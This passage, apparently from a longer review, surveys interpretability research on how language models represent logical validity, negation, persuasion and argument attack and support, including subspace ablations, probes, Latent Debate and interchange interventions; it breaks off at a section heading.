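Each item gives a rule, a fact and a conclusion, and the model answers 1 if the conclusion follows and 2 if it doesn't. The table shows the four forms for the rule "If the desk is cool, then it is pink".

| Form | Fact | Conclusion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | The desk is cool | The desk is pink | valid |
| Denying the antecedent | The desk is not cool | The desk is not pink | invalid |
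| Affirming the consequent | The desk is pink | The desk is cool | invalid |
| Modus tollens | The desk is not pink | The desk is not cool | valid |

The model has to combine whether the fact concerns the "if" part or the "then" part with whether the fact is negative, because neither alone determines the verdict. Each form also has a version whose rule ends in a negative ("then it is not pink"), which makes eight conditions. With 14 kinds of wording, 48 sets of content, and both ordinary and nonsense words, this gives 10,752 items. The researchers dropped 32 of them because a noun and a verb shared a stem.

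They tested the subspaces on three sets of 256 items. The first had new content in familiar wordings, the second had three kinds of wording absent from training (such as "The set of trains is a subset of the set of bolts"), and the third used nonsense words. The table averages the results for a rank-2 subspace at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B and a rank-1 subspace at layer 21 of Gemma-4-12B.

| Task | Intact | Subspace deleted | Only subspace kept |
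|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional arguments (three sets) | 99%, 97%, 97% | 51%, 50%, 51% | 99%, 96%, 96% |
| Knowledge questions with two options | 83% | largely unchanged | at or below chance |
| Recalling which word was in a list | 100% | largely unchanged | at or below chance |
| Multi-step deduction | 86% | lower | lower |

The other controls, including one-digit multiplication and naming the ink colour of a colour word, followed the same pattern as the knowledge questions. When the models continued a Wikipedia passage, deleting the subspace barely changed their predictions, whereas keeping only the subspace changed them a great deal.

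The deletion result is better evidence than the keep result because the researchers chose the subspace by training for the keep intervention, then reused it for deletion. Keeping only that subspace puts the model in an unusual state, in which it might reach the right answers by a route it doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) showed how changing a subspace can affect a model's output through such a route. If that had happened here, deleting the subspace from the intact model should have done little harm.

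Training can also exaggerate a subspace's effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, had Qwen2.5-0.5B complete a film review with "great" or "terrible". Copying one learned direction from a review of the opposite kind moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole review did. The training had rewarded large effects, and most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the network's own effect. Kean and Boix-Adserà train their subspace to reproduce the intact model's answers, so there is less reason to expect exaggeration.

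### Machinery or verdict

Kean and Boix-Adserà conclude that the models have "functionally specialized machinery" for logical inference. But the subspace may hold only the verdict that other parts of the model have computed.

An intervention at layer 22 changes only what the later layers receive. The earlier layers have already run on complete activations, so they could already have found the rule and compared it with the fact and the conclusion. The later layers receive only two numbers per token in Qwen3-8B and one in Gemma-4-12B, with no other access to the premises, so most of the reasoning must be finished by layer 22.

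The results at other layers fit this reading. The smallest sufficient rank falls sharply with depth, as expected if early layers need many details of the argument and later ones need little more than the answer. Linear probes decode validity almost perfectly by layer 21 in Qwen3-8B and layer 24 in Gemma-4-12B, close to the layers where the small subspaces are sufficient.

The verdict reading also predicts the results on the control tasks. Deleting the verdict on an argument would force the model to guess about that argument, but it wouldn't affect a multiplication. Keeping only two of the 4,096 numbers per token would ruin almost any other task, because two numbers can hardly carry, for example, a list of 48 words and a question about it. If this reading is right, the same method should find a small subspace for the answers to other kinds of question, with the same selective effects. Kean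 and Boix-Adserà leave subspaces for other tasks to future work, so we don't yet know whether logic is unusual in having one.

The subspace might hold more than the verdict, for two reasons. First, in Gemma-4-12B, activations in a rank-2 subspace cluster by argument form, so they carry some information about how the argument is built. However, a rank-1 subspace was enough to preserve that model's answers, so the model may not need this information. Second, the later layers could combine the numbers from different tokens, which would leave a small part of the inference to those layers.

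Even if the subspace carries only the verdict, the finding is significant. The subspace works for nonsense words and for wordings it wasn't trained on, which is hard to explain if the model memorised a separate answer for each wording. The model's answers also depend on the subspace, which a probe alone can't establish. But deleting the subspace only makes the verdicts random, so this doesn't show that changing the state would turn "valid" into "invalid".

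#### Labels and a general "yes"

Since the models answer 1 or 2, the subspace might carry only the choice between those labels. To check, Kean and Boix-Adserà asked the same knowledge questions with the labels 1 and 2 and with A and B. The intact models' accuracy on the two versions differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. At the last layer they examined, deleting the rank-2 logic subspace from Qwen3-8B reduced accuracy on the 1/2 version to zero but did not reduce it on the A/B version, so that late subspace carries the labels. In Gemma-4-12B the contrast was smaller, and accuracy fell somewhat in every format. At layer 22 of Qwen3-8B and layer 21 of Gemma-4-12B, deletion largely spared accuracy on the knowledge questions, so the subspaces there do more than carry the labels.

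This control doesn't rule out that the deleted subspace carries the general signal for "yes" or "true" that complicated the steering results. The knowledge questions and the word-recall and colour tasks all ask the model to choose between two options, not to judge whether something is right. Only the multi-step deduction task asks whether a statement is true or false, and deleting the subspace lowered the models' scores on it.

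A result from the keep intervention supports the same conclusion. When the researchers kept only the rank-2 logic subspace in Qwen3-8B, the model could tell English sentences from strings of nonsense words from layer 26 onwards, but could do the word-recall task only from layer 30. One explanation is that the subspace at layer 26 carries a positive or negative judgment that isn't specific to logic, and that the choice between labels is added only in later layers. A simple control would be to ask the model whether ordinary factual statements are true, using the same two labels. If deleting the layer-22 subspace also reduced accuracy on this task to chance, the subspace would not be specific to logic.

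### Several steps of deduction

The multi-step questions come from a version of ProntoQA and concern invented categories. One item's premises include that all blints are snicks and that Hannah is a blint, and it asks whether Hannah is a snick. Questions whose answer is true take one to three steps. An earlier version was flawed because every question whose answer was false mentioned a category absent from the premises. Qwen3-8B scored 99.8% on that version and 73.6% after Kean and Boix-Adserà fixed it. Gemma-4-12B scores 98.9% on the fixed version, so Qwen3-8B's accuracy can fall much less than Gemma's before reaching chance, which is 50%.

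Both interventions lowered performance, and the paper doesn't explain why. The drop from deleting the subspace suggests that one-step and multi-step deduction share something, though it could be the general signal for "true". The drop from keeping only the subspace is evidence against it containing general machinery for deduction, which should have been enough for several steps too. If the subspace instead represents the verdict, the answer to a multi-step question may not exist yet at layer 22, or it may lie in other directions.

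### The components that do the reasoning

Other studies have looked for the parts of a network that work out a conclusion. In an early example, *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) traced GPT-2 Medium's completion of "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" to a small set of attention heads, called a circuit. Some heads initially favour B because it followed "A are" in the first premise. Another head suppresses B after it has appeared twice, and others carry C to the end of the sentence.

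They tested the circuit by replacing the output of attention heads with its average. The circuit was both necessary and sufficient for syllogisms about letters and for syllogisms whose premises were true statements in ordinary words. With false premises, such as "All people are blond", it was still necessary but no longer sufficient. They attribute this to other heads that bring in knowledge of the world. The model completed more than 60% of items correctly for only four of the 15 valid forms they tried, and the circuit was necessary and sufficient for all four.

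This task is easier than judging validity. Every pair of premises has a valid conclusion, so the model never has to reject an invalid argument, and it can pick out C by suppressing repeated terms, without understanding what "all" means. Kim and colleagues note that this mechanism differs from the way human experts apply rules of inference.

*Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) studies deductions with several steps. The researchers had models write out deductions in a symbolic format and changed one fact or rule at a time to find which attention heads responded. About 3% of the heads were specialised for this task. Heads that read the facts tend to be in earlier layers than heads that choose the next premise or rule. Disabling these circuits greatly reduced performance on ProntoQA and on ProofWriter, a similar benchmark, but only slightly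 reduced it on general knowledge questions.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes specialised heads that carry out distinct phases of reasoning, but it analysed only prompts that the models answered correctly. Maltoni and Ferrara (2025) found in *Toward Mechanistic Explanation of Deductive Reasoning in Language Models* that induction heads complete and chain rules in a small model. These heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came after it.

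These studies describe inference as a series of operations in different heads and layers, which makes it less likely that one or two directions at a single layer carry out the reasoning. An experimenter could connect the two findings by disabling the heads that match facts to rules and checking whether activations in Kean and Boix-Adserà's subspace still separate valid from invalid arguments.

### Subspaces shared by different ways of writing a proof

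If a model represents logical structure, the same structure should appear whether a proof is in English or in symbols. Fang, Thai and Lei (2026), in *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, recorded activations for proofs written in both forms and kept the 32 directions along which the two sets of activations were most strongly correlated. Strengthening the part of the activation that lay in the subspace spanned by these directions, while the model reasoned step by step, raised accuracy by 1.6 to 11 points across five models and four tests of logical reasoning. Random directions gave no systematic gain. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy went from 65.2% to 65.0%.

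The gains show that the subspace is useful, but it isn't clear that it represents logic. An English proof about Tweety and its symbolic counterpart have the same subject as well as the same logic, so the method will find directions for both. Fang and colleagues measured how much of each token's activation lay in the subspace and found that this share was largest for names and concepts and smaller for negations and quantifiers such as "all". The average share over a chain of reasoning predicted whether its answer was correct with an AUC of at most about 0.65. Fang and colleagues didn't delete the subspace, so we don't know whether the model needs it.

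In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) compared six ways of writing the same reasoning, including English, Chinese, Python and mathematical notation. They averaged the activations for each of 18 concepts, such as modus ponens or the greatest common divisor, and found 10 directions that captured most of the differences between the averages. When they replaced the values along those 10 directions with the values from another version of the same problem, the model kept 90% to 96% of its ten most likely next tokens. When they replaced the whole activation, it kept only 44% to 56%.

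A high score here means that the swap did little damage, and swapping 10 random dimensions scored about 99%. The deletion test is more informative. Deleting the concept directions changed the output, but in four of the five models the change was less than a tenth as large as when five directions for the form of writing were deleted. The concept directions also indicate which kind of reasoning a text contains, not whether that reasoning is valid.

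#### Single operations

In *Is Inference Mediated by Distinct Semantic Structures in LLMs?*, Aljaafari, Valentino and Freitas (2026) asked whether models represent the kind of change that breaks an inference, as well as whether the inference holds. They started from pairs in which one sentence follows from another, such as "The company hired three new engineers last month" and "The company hired new engineers". They then changed the second sentence in one of six ways, for instance by negating it, replacing "hired" with "fired", or replacing "engineers" with "designers". They used the resulting 1,800 pairs to measure how each kind of change affects the activations.

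A classifier identified the operation from this difference with 85% to 99% accuracy, depending on the model and the component. Three of the operations always produce a contradiction and the other three always produce a sentence that neither follows nor conflicts, so a classifier given only the verdict would be right a third of the time. The activations therefore distinguish the operations to some extent, although the classifier could also have relied on traces of particular words such as "not".

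The subspaces for the six operations overlapped, and the negation subspace responded barely more to negation than to the other changes. Steering with these directions changed the verdicts of three of the four models. The exception was Gemma-3-4B, where steering had almost no effect even though its subspaces were the most distinct. How clearly an operation stands out in the activations therefore seems to be a poor guide to how much a single direction controls the answer.

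### Negation

Six of the eight conditions in Kean and Boix-Adserà's test contain a negation, so a model must process negation to reach most of the verdicts. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that models can have this ability even when their answers don't show it. Six models completed sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They scored the right answer above the wrong one in 92% to 97% of sentences without "not", but in only 45% to 58% of negated sentences. Yet adding "not" shifted their scores in the right direction more than 95% of the time.

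Attention in the later layers pushed the models back towards familiar associations such as "frog". Disabling it from the best-scoring layer onwards raised accuracy on the negated sentences to between 64% and 69%, though the researchers chose that layer using the same sentences. In the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, attention heads promoted words related to the negated idea, such as "solid" for "not gas", in more than 80% of the examples and suppressed words related to the original idea in more than 30%.

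Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, give a different account. They found that models suppress the original answer and promote a preferred alternative of the same type, such as "Paris" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. When the suppression is too weak, the model repeats the original answer, "Madrid". Across eight models, this happened in 37% to 71% of the cases in which the model had answered the original question correctly. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. Repetition was more common when a model was more confident of the original answer.

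In Gemma 3-12B, negation shifted the activation at the end of the prompt in a similar direction across many questions, and subtracting that direction restored the original answer in up to 49% of cases. Tariq, Cong and colleagues (*Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*) report that a small set of features in Gemma-2-27B responds to "no", "never", "fail" and "un-" alike, even in sentences with made-up words. They also report that manipulating these features inverts the model's logical state.

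Negation therefore seems to have its own mechanisms. If Kean and Boix-Adserà's subspace included them, deleting it should make a model mishandle "not" outside logic problems too. Their control tasks don't test this, but sentences like those about amphibians would.

### Outside the tests

All these experiments concern single inferences or chains of deductive steps. None includes an objection or a reply to one, and the verdicts have no degrees of strength. The knowledge questions in *Logical subspace in LLMs* include some on informal fallacies, but the score averages them with questions on dozens of other subjects.

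A subspace for deductive validity would also be of limited use in the dispute about the bridge, because the driver's argument is deductively invalid at every stage, while any internal state that tracks whether the argument still stands would have to change at each turn.

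## Looking for argument strength, attack and support inside the model

To train a probe, a researcher needs a label for every example. Validity is easy to label because a program can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but no program can work out how strong the driver's argument about the bridge is. People can rate its strength, but their ratings also reflect how well the argument is written and whether they already agree with its conclusion, as the experiment on oil drilling suggested.

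A probe learns whatever best predicts its labels, so the choice of label largely determines what it measures. The table lists four options.

| Label | Example | What the probe might read instead of strength |
|---|---|---|
| Human rating | Annotators give the driver's argument 5 out of 7 | Style, length, popularity of the conclusion |
| Persuasion outcome | The passenger agrees to take another route | The passenger's wording, mood or circumstances |
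| Formal score | QuAD gives the argument 0.375 | Number of objections, order of the turns |
| Effect of a new fact | Annotators say a new fact makes the closure less likely | Negative words in the new fact |

*NLI under the Microscope* (2025) describes δ-NLI, a dataset with labels of the last kind. Each item has a premise, a hypothesis that the premise neither establishes nor contradicts, and an update that makes the hypothesis more or less likely. Annotators only have to agree on the direction of the change, not on what a rating of 5 out of 7 means.

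### Essay grades

Nobody seems to have published a probe trained on ratings of argument quality. In the nearest work, *Activations as Features*, Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025) used grades for school essays from a public collection of eight sets, each answering a different question. They trained a separate probe on the output of each attention head at the last token, using seven sets, and tested it on the eighth. The probes for Qwen3-8B agreed with the human graders at an average weighted kappa of 0.654, compared with 0.597 for the best earlier grading system.

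The comparison favours the probes, because Chi and colleagues reported whichever head did best on the test essays. Llama-2-7B, another of their models, has 1,024 heads to choose from. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that the result therefore doesn't show probes grade better than the earlier systems.

It also isn't clear what the probes measure. The overall grade reflects grammar and fluency as well as content, and the soundness of the reasoning isn't graded separately. The probes for different traits pointed in different directions, which might mean that the model represents these traits separately. But the prompt told the model which trait to evaluate, so some of the difference may come from the instruction.

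### Formal scores that a probe can't tell apart

Formal scores don't depend on anyone's opinion, and there is some evidence that probes can recover exact quantities of this kind. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave models sequences of symbols from hidden Markov models, which are systems that move at random between unseen states and produce a symbol at each step. After each symbol, Bayes' theorem gives an exact probability for every unseen state, and linear probes recovered these probabilities from the activations. The measure of success was

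R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the correct value, ŷ the probe's prediction and ȳ the average correct value. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average. The probes scored higher than controls trained on shuffled or random values.

But a model could do well at this task by tracking only the probabilities of the next symbol. In one of the systems, these probabilities and those of the unseen states are linear functions of each other, so no linear probe can show which of the two the model represents.

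Scores for arguments have the same problem. If the training items contain only arguments without objections and arguments with one unanswered objection, grounded semantics scores them 1 and 0, QuAD 0.5 and 0.25, and the h-categoriser 1 and 0.5. Each of these scores is a linear function of the others (QuAD's is 0.25 plus a quarter of the grounded score), so probes trained on them will have identical R². Adding arguments with an answered objection removes this linear relationship, because the three methods score those arguments 1, 0.375 and 0.67.

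### Probes for persuasion

Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained probes on conversations in which one person tries to persuade another. The probes used activations from layer 26 of Llama-3.2-3B, a small model. One probe predicted whether the attempt succeeded. Others predicted the listener's personality traits and whether the persuader was appealing to logic, emotion or credibility. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, about 100 for each class.

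They tested the probes on two other collections. In PersuasionForGood, one person tries to get another to donate to the charity Save the Children, and the attempt counts as successful if the listener donates. In DailyPersuasion, GPT models generate both sides of conversations about everyday matters, and a GPT-4 model labels the outcome. They gave the probe each conversation up to a given turn and measured the probe's AUC at that turn.

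In the conversations between people, which average 20 turns, the AUC was highest at turns 8, 10 and 12, when listeners usually say whether they will donate. It was lower during the greetings and fell again during the goodbyes, so the extra text after the decision made the outcome harder to detect. In DailyPersuasion, the AUC stayed low until the last turns and reached 1 at the second-to-last turn.

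Asking Llama-3.2-3B directly whether the listener was persuaded gave peaks of nearly the same height as the probe's, at about the same turns. The probe's main advantage for detecting success is therefore speed, since it can reuse activations the model has already computed. For the type of appeal, the probe's answers were closer to GPT-4.1-Nano's than the prompted model's were. Matching GPT-4.1-Nano is a weak standard, because a GPT-4 model and a human annotator agreed only modestly on these labels (a kappa of 0.33). Neither method was consistently better at predicting personality.

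Some of the other figures are less impressive than they look. The probe classified 95% of whole DailyPersuasion conversations correctly, but the published accuracy, precision and recall imply that more than 90% of those conversations ended in success, so a probe that always answered "persuaded" would have scored above 90%. For the AUC tests, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write additional failed attempts to balance the classes better. If machine-written refusals are blunter than real ones, they are easier to detect. The researchers also chose layer 26 partly because probes did well there on DailyPersuasion itself.

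#### Reading the listener

A larger problem for studying argument strength is that the probe responds to what the listener says. When the researchers deleted "No" or "Not" from a refusal, the probe's reading flipped from unpersuaded to persuaded. In one conversation where persuasion failed, the reading moved toward persuaded at the end, when the speakers wished each other a good day.

A persuasion probe should behave this way, except for the reaction to pleasantries. Suppose the driver answers the objection with the irrelevant remark about the app's new logo, and the passenger says "Fair enough, let's take the other road". A perfect persuasion probe outputs "persuaded". If the driver gives the good reply about the other city and the passenger says "No, I still don't trust it", the probe outputs "unpersuaded". In both cases, the output is the opposite of the grounded status of the driver's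 argument.

Outcomes also depend on the listener's circumstances. One conversation in PersuasionForGood opens with the persuader asking how much the listener would like to donate, and the listener offers five dollars before hearing any reason to. In another, the listener refuses because money is too tight at home, which no argument about the charity's merits could change.

A better test would stop the conversation just before the listener replies and train the probe to predict the outcome from the argument alone. The probe would then have to use features of the argument or the speaker. It might still use eloquence, so the training data would need to include good arguments that failed and bad ones that succeeded.

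### When the model is the one persuaded

The probes above were applied to a model observing other speakers. Another way to look for a representation of argument strength is to examine a model's internals when an argument changes the model's own answer. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) did this with multiple-choice questions in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*. They took questions that four models answered correctly and added a passage that argued for a particular wrong option using logic, credibility or emotion. They then studied the cases where the model switched to that option.

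A few attention heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the change. In Llama-3, the most important was head 24 of layer 17, which attends to one of the options and copies its identity into the activation that determines the answer. Sun and colleagues restored only this head's attention pattern from the run without the persuasive passage, and the probability of the correct option rose by 42 percentage points on average, compared with 47 when they restored the head's whole output.

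The researchers then found that the head attends most to the option with the highest value along a single direction in the activations. Heads in earlier layers raise or lower an option's value after attending to keywords in the passage, such as "Nigeria" where the passage argues for Nigeria. The researchers could steer the model to any option by setting this value manually. They found the same mechanism in four families of models.

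Sun and colleagues conclude that the heads "route, rather than reason". The evidence supports this well for the heads that copy the option, so an argument can change a model's answer without that part of the network weighing its merits. The evidence is less conclusive for the earlier heads. All the passages argued for wrong answers, and the study kept only successful attempts, so it can't show whether a good argument would raise the value more than a bad one. The earlier heads could be tested with a passage that mentions Nigeria in order to argue against it. If the value for Nigeria still rises, the heads are responding to the mention, and if it falls, they distinguish support from attack.

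Even after successful persuasion, linear probes could distinguish the correct option from the promoted one at the point where the copying heads read the options. Sun and colleagues used this difference to train a small correction to those heads. It raised accuracy on persuasive prompts by 12 to 41 points, depending on the model, and left at least 95% of the answers to ordinary prompts unchanged. The models still had information about which option was right, but their answers didn't depend on it enough.

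### Latent Debate

*Latent Debate* (Chen, Yin and Toni, 2025) applies the terms attack and support to a model's activations. The prompt is a claim, such as that the city of Zhangzhou is in China, followed by the words "The statement is True or False:". Chen and colleagues treat the activations at the last five or six tokens, in every layer but the final one, as arguments for or against the claim.

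They first apply the logit lens to each activation, which turns it into word scores using the step the model normally applies to its final activation. They compare the scores for "True" and "False", rescale the result to run from −1 for False to 1 for True, and multiply it by a weight for the token. The product is the argument's initial strength, τ.

Next they connect the arguments in a graph. Within a layer, each token's argument points to the next token's, and the last token's argument points to the last token's argument in the layer above. A connection counts as support if the two arguments have the same sign and as attack if they don't. A gradual semantics then computes the final strength σ of each argument a from the arguments b that point to it:

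E(a) = Σ σ(b)

σ(a) = tanh(E(a)) + τ(a) × (1 − tanh|E(a)|),

where tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The sign of the last argument in the top layer of the graph is the predicted answer.

Suppose an activation leans towards True, with τ = 0.4, and the only argument pointing to it has a strength of −0.6. Then E = −0.6 and tanh(0.6) = 0.537, so σ = −0.537 + 0.4 × 0.463 = −0.35, which means the argument now counts towards False.

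This calculation doesn't use the labels "attack" and "support". E adds up the signed strengths regardless of connection type, which records only whether the signs match. The rule also gives strange results for real arguments, though Chen and colleagues illustrate it with one about whether to play football in the afternoon. In the bridge exchange, let the driver's two arguments each have an initial strength of 0.5 and the passenger's objection −0.5.

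- With A alone, σ(A) = 0.5.
- After B, σ(A) = −0.462 + 0.5 × 0.538 = −0.19.
- After C, σ(B) = 0.462 − 0.5 × 0.538 = 0.19, and σ(A) = 0.191 + 0.5 × 0.809 = 0.60.

The reply turns the objection into support, so the complaint that the app has shown wrong data all day counts in favour of the closure. A ends up stronger than it would be without the objection, which cannot happen in QuAD.

#### What the agreement shows

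Chen and colleagues offer this as a surrogate model, a simple system that imitates a complicated one so that people can study it. They measured how often its answers matched the language model's on six sets of 500 claims, and compared it with simpler ways of combining the same readings. The table gives the average agreement.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent debate | 83.6% | 92.4% | 96.6% |
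| Latent debate without token weights | 80.1% | 90.8% | 95.0% |
| Average of all readings | 80.0% | 90.8% | 90.0% |
| Majority vote | 80.0% | 92.3% | 87.9% |
| One reading chosen at random | 70.5% | 70.8% | 67.8% |
| Last token, second-last layer only | 87.0% | 97.2% | 95.4% |

The last row gives a simpler explanation for most of the 97% figure for the 13-billion-parameter model. For two of the three models, a single activation read just before the output predicts the answer better than the whole debate does. By that point, the model has nearly finished computing its answer, and the debate includes this activation as its last argument. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the debate has no significant advantage in agreement over reading a single activation.

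The token weights also complicate the comparison because they come from a separate network, not the model under study. That network measures how much deleting a word changes a sentence's meaning. Without the weights, the debate does no better than a plain average for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The graph itself seems to help only for Llama 2 13B.

Chen and colleagues reply that a single activation imitates only the answer, while the debate also mirrors the model's internal structure. Agreement on answers doesn't test whether the debate mirrors that structure, and their comparison of different graphs is evidence against it. The model's activation for each token feeds directly into that token's activation in the next layer, but the chosen graph leaves out these links except at the last token. When Chen and colleagues added them for the other tokens in two alternative graphs, agreement for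 Llama 3.1 8B fell from 84% to 59% in one and 48% in the other.

An intervention could test the claim about structure. The experimenter would replace one middle-layer activation with the corresponding one from a claim the model rejects, recompute the debate, and check whether the model's answer changes when the debate predicts it will. If the answer and the prediction often disagree, the graph only summarises the readings. Chen and colleagues compare predictions without changing any of the model's activations.

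#### Disagreement as a sign of error

The readings help predict the model's mistakes. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on features of the debate to predict when the model would give a false answer, which they call a hallucination. Its average AUC was 0.82, the same as that of an existing method that trains a classifier on the last layer's activations. When they trained both classifiers on one set of claims and tested them on the other five, the one using debate features did better, with an AUC of 0.75 compared with 0.69.

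The most informative feature was the variance of the initial strengths, particularly in the middle layers. For example, Llama 3.1 8B accepts the false claim that J is the most common letter in English writing, and the readings for that claim conflict. On its own, this variance had an average AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.71 for the variance of the final strengths, after the debate, and 0.58 for the number of attacks. So disagreement between the readings is a sign of error, but the features that depend on the graph are less informative than the ones that don't.

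Chen and colleagues also tried a different lens, trained to make each layer's reading match the final output. On three sets of claims, it raised agreement from 87% to 93% but lowered the AUC for detecting errors from 0.87 to 0.67. Making the readings match the answer more closely can evidently hide the conflict that made them useful.

None of this shows that the model tracks attacks between arguments in its input, since the input is a single claim with no arguments about it. Chen and colleagues describe their arguments as metaphorical. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) presents a system with real arguments. A language model supplies evidence for and against a claim, such as that Ukraine will join the EU before 2030, and then for and against that evidence. A gradual semantics then computes how confident to be in the claim. Here the attacks hold between stated arguments, but a program outside the model combines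 them.

### Probes for relations between statements

No published probe appears to test whether a model's activations represent one stated argument as attacking or supporting another. Researchers have mostly studied how models judge these relations by looking at their outputs. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) had models up to GPT-5.2 classify relations as support, attack or neutral.

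A model's output probabilities can contain information that its written answer lacks. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) extracted attack and support relations from debates, either by only asking a model for them or by also using the probabilities the model gave to each type. With questions alone, speakers were attacking their own arguments in 17.8% of the attacks found and supporting someone else's in 14.9% of the supports. Using the probabilities cut these figures to 7.2% and 1.1%. Not all of these are errors, since people sometimes correct themselves or agree with an opponent, but the paper found that the question-only method often relied on similar wording.

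The closest work on activations and other internal states looks at discourse relations between neighbouring statements, such as cause, contrast and concession. In *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set*, Eichin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained probes to sort pairs of passages in 13 languages into 17 relations. The probes used attention scores, which show how strongly each head connects the two passages. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the probe was right 49.1% of the time, slightly better than a system trained specifically for the task (47.9%). Probes on larger models beat that system by up to 10.3 points.

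These probes were small two-layer networks, so they could have learned some of the relations themselves instead of reading them from the model. The labels are also too broad for arguments. The adversative class covers both concession and contrast, so it includes sentences like "Ana likes tea, but Ben likes coffee", in which neither clause attacks the other.

Two studies have intervened inside the model. Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, gave GPT-2 medium the beginning of a sentence and two ways to finish it. For example, "Bob is hungry, so" should end with him going to the canteen, and "Bob is hungry, but" with the canteen being closed. Copying activations between the two versions through about 0.2% of the model's connections restored roughly 90% of its preference for the right ending. A circuit for a different task, predicting which name comes next, restored only about half.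 Circuits found with one scheme for annotating discourse also worked for others.

In *For What Reason?* (Bhattacharyya and Wein, 2026), Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B had to fill in "able" or "unable". If a person studied hard and wants to pass, the correct answer is "able" after "so" and "unable" after "yet". The answers reverse for a person who broke rules and wants to join the team, and reverse again if that person did not break rules, so the model must combine the connecting word with the rest of the sentence. Copying the activation at "so" or "yet" from the opposite sentence changed the answer in the early to middle layers. At the last token, the same swap began to work around layer 15 of 32 in Llama, which suggests that the information had moved there by then.

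These experiments show that models use the relation between two statements, but in both of them a connecting word marks the relation. The passenger's objection to the driver contains no "but" or "yet". A model may also handle these words correctly in a familiar sentence without having learned much about their meaning. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025) tested whether models could draw conclusions about invented things from connecting words, and every model performed at chance on concession, the relation closest to a rebuttal.

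A probe for attack and support would need items whose answer can't be guessed from a connecting word or from the objection alone. One way to write such items is to keep a sentence fixed and change what comes before it, as in this table for "The app has shown wrong data all day".

| Argument before the sentence | Relation |
|---|---|
| The app reports the bridge closed, so it is closed | attack |
| The app sent us down a closed road this morning, so we shouldn't rely on it | support |
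| A police officer turned me back at the bridge, so it is closed | neither |

A probe that uses only the last sentence can do no better than chance. The earlier arguments might still give clues, so each should also appear with other sentences that relate to it differently. If a probe trained on such items worked on new topics, that would be the first direct evidence that a model's activations distinguish relations such as attack and support.

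Identifying which arguments attack or support each other is only part of evaluating them, as GPT-4o's rankings for *Twelve Angry Men* showed. A model could represent the driver's reply as attacking the passenger's objection, and the objection as attacking the driver's first argument, without combining these relations to restore the first argument.

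## Designing a causal test for defeat and reinstatement

Suppose a model accepts the driver's first argument again because it has computed that the passenger's objection fails. After reading the reply and before giving its verdict, the model should have an internal state that records whether the objection stands. Changing that state should change the verdict on the first argument, even if the words of the exchange stay the same. An interchange intervention can test this prediction by copying part of the activations from one run of a model into another. Nobody appears to have run one on reinstatement yet, so the experiment on the bridge exchange is only a design, and its results are invented.

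### Matching a network to a program

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, trained a small network on a puzzle about two pairs of objects. The answer is True if both pairs match or if neither does. A natural program checks whether the first pair matches, then whether the second does, and compares the results.

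To test whether the network works this way, one first asks what the program would do if one of its variables changed. On the objects A, A, B, B, both pairs match and the answer is True. On A, B, C, D, the left pair doesn't match. If we copy the value of "left pair matches" from the second run into the first, the program's answer becomes False. The researchers copy the corresponding part of the network's activations between the same two runs and check whether the network also answers False. Their measure is interchange intervention accuracy:

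IIA = (swaps after which network and program agree) / (all swaps).

If the two always agree, the program is a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler description that correctly predicts both the network's ordinary answers and the effects of interventions on it.

The difficulty is knowing which part of the activations to copy, because a variable may be spread over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that should answer True only if its inputs x₁ and x₂ are both 1. It has two neurons,

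h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and answers True if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. Suppose we want to copy x₁ from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1). The program would then have two 1s and answer True. But copying the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network answers False. Each neuron mixes the two inputs. If we rotate the pair (h₁, h₂) by 20 degrees, the new first coordinate is exactly x₁, and copying that coordinate gives 1.88 and the answer True.

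Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation by training. As in the ablation experiments, let the columns of U be the directions that span a subspace. The swap replaces the activation in the receiving run with

h_receiving + UUᵀ(h_donor − h_receiving),

so that the part inside the subspace comes from the donor run and the rest stays as it was. Training adjusts U until the network's answers after swaps match the program's, without changing the network's weights.

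On the puzzle, the search reached an IIA of 100% in the network's first layer, compared with at most 73% for groups of individual neurons. An alternative program that stored only the identity of the first object scored about 50%, which is chance level.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by one word, such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". A program with a variable for whether the first word entails the second matched the model perfectly. But when the researchers searched inside the subspace for that variable, they could split it almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word, so the model had stored the two words there rather than whether one entails the other. Similarly, a subspace that seems to record the defeat of an objection could contain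 only the words of the reply.

### A program for the bridge exchange

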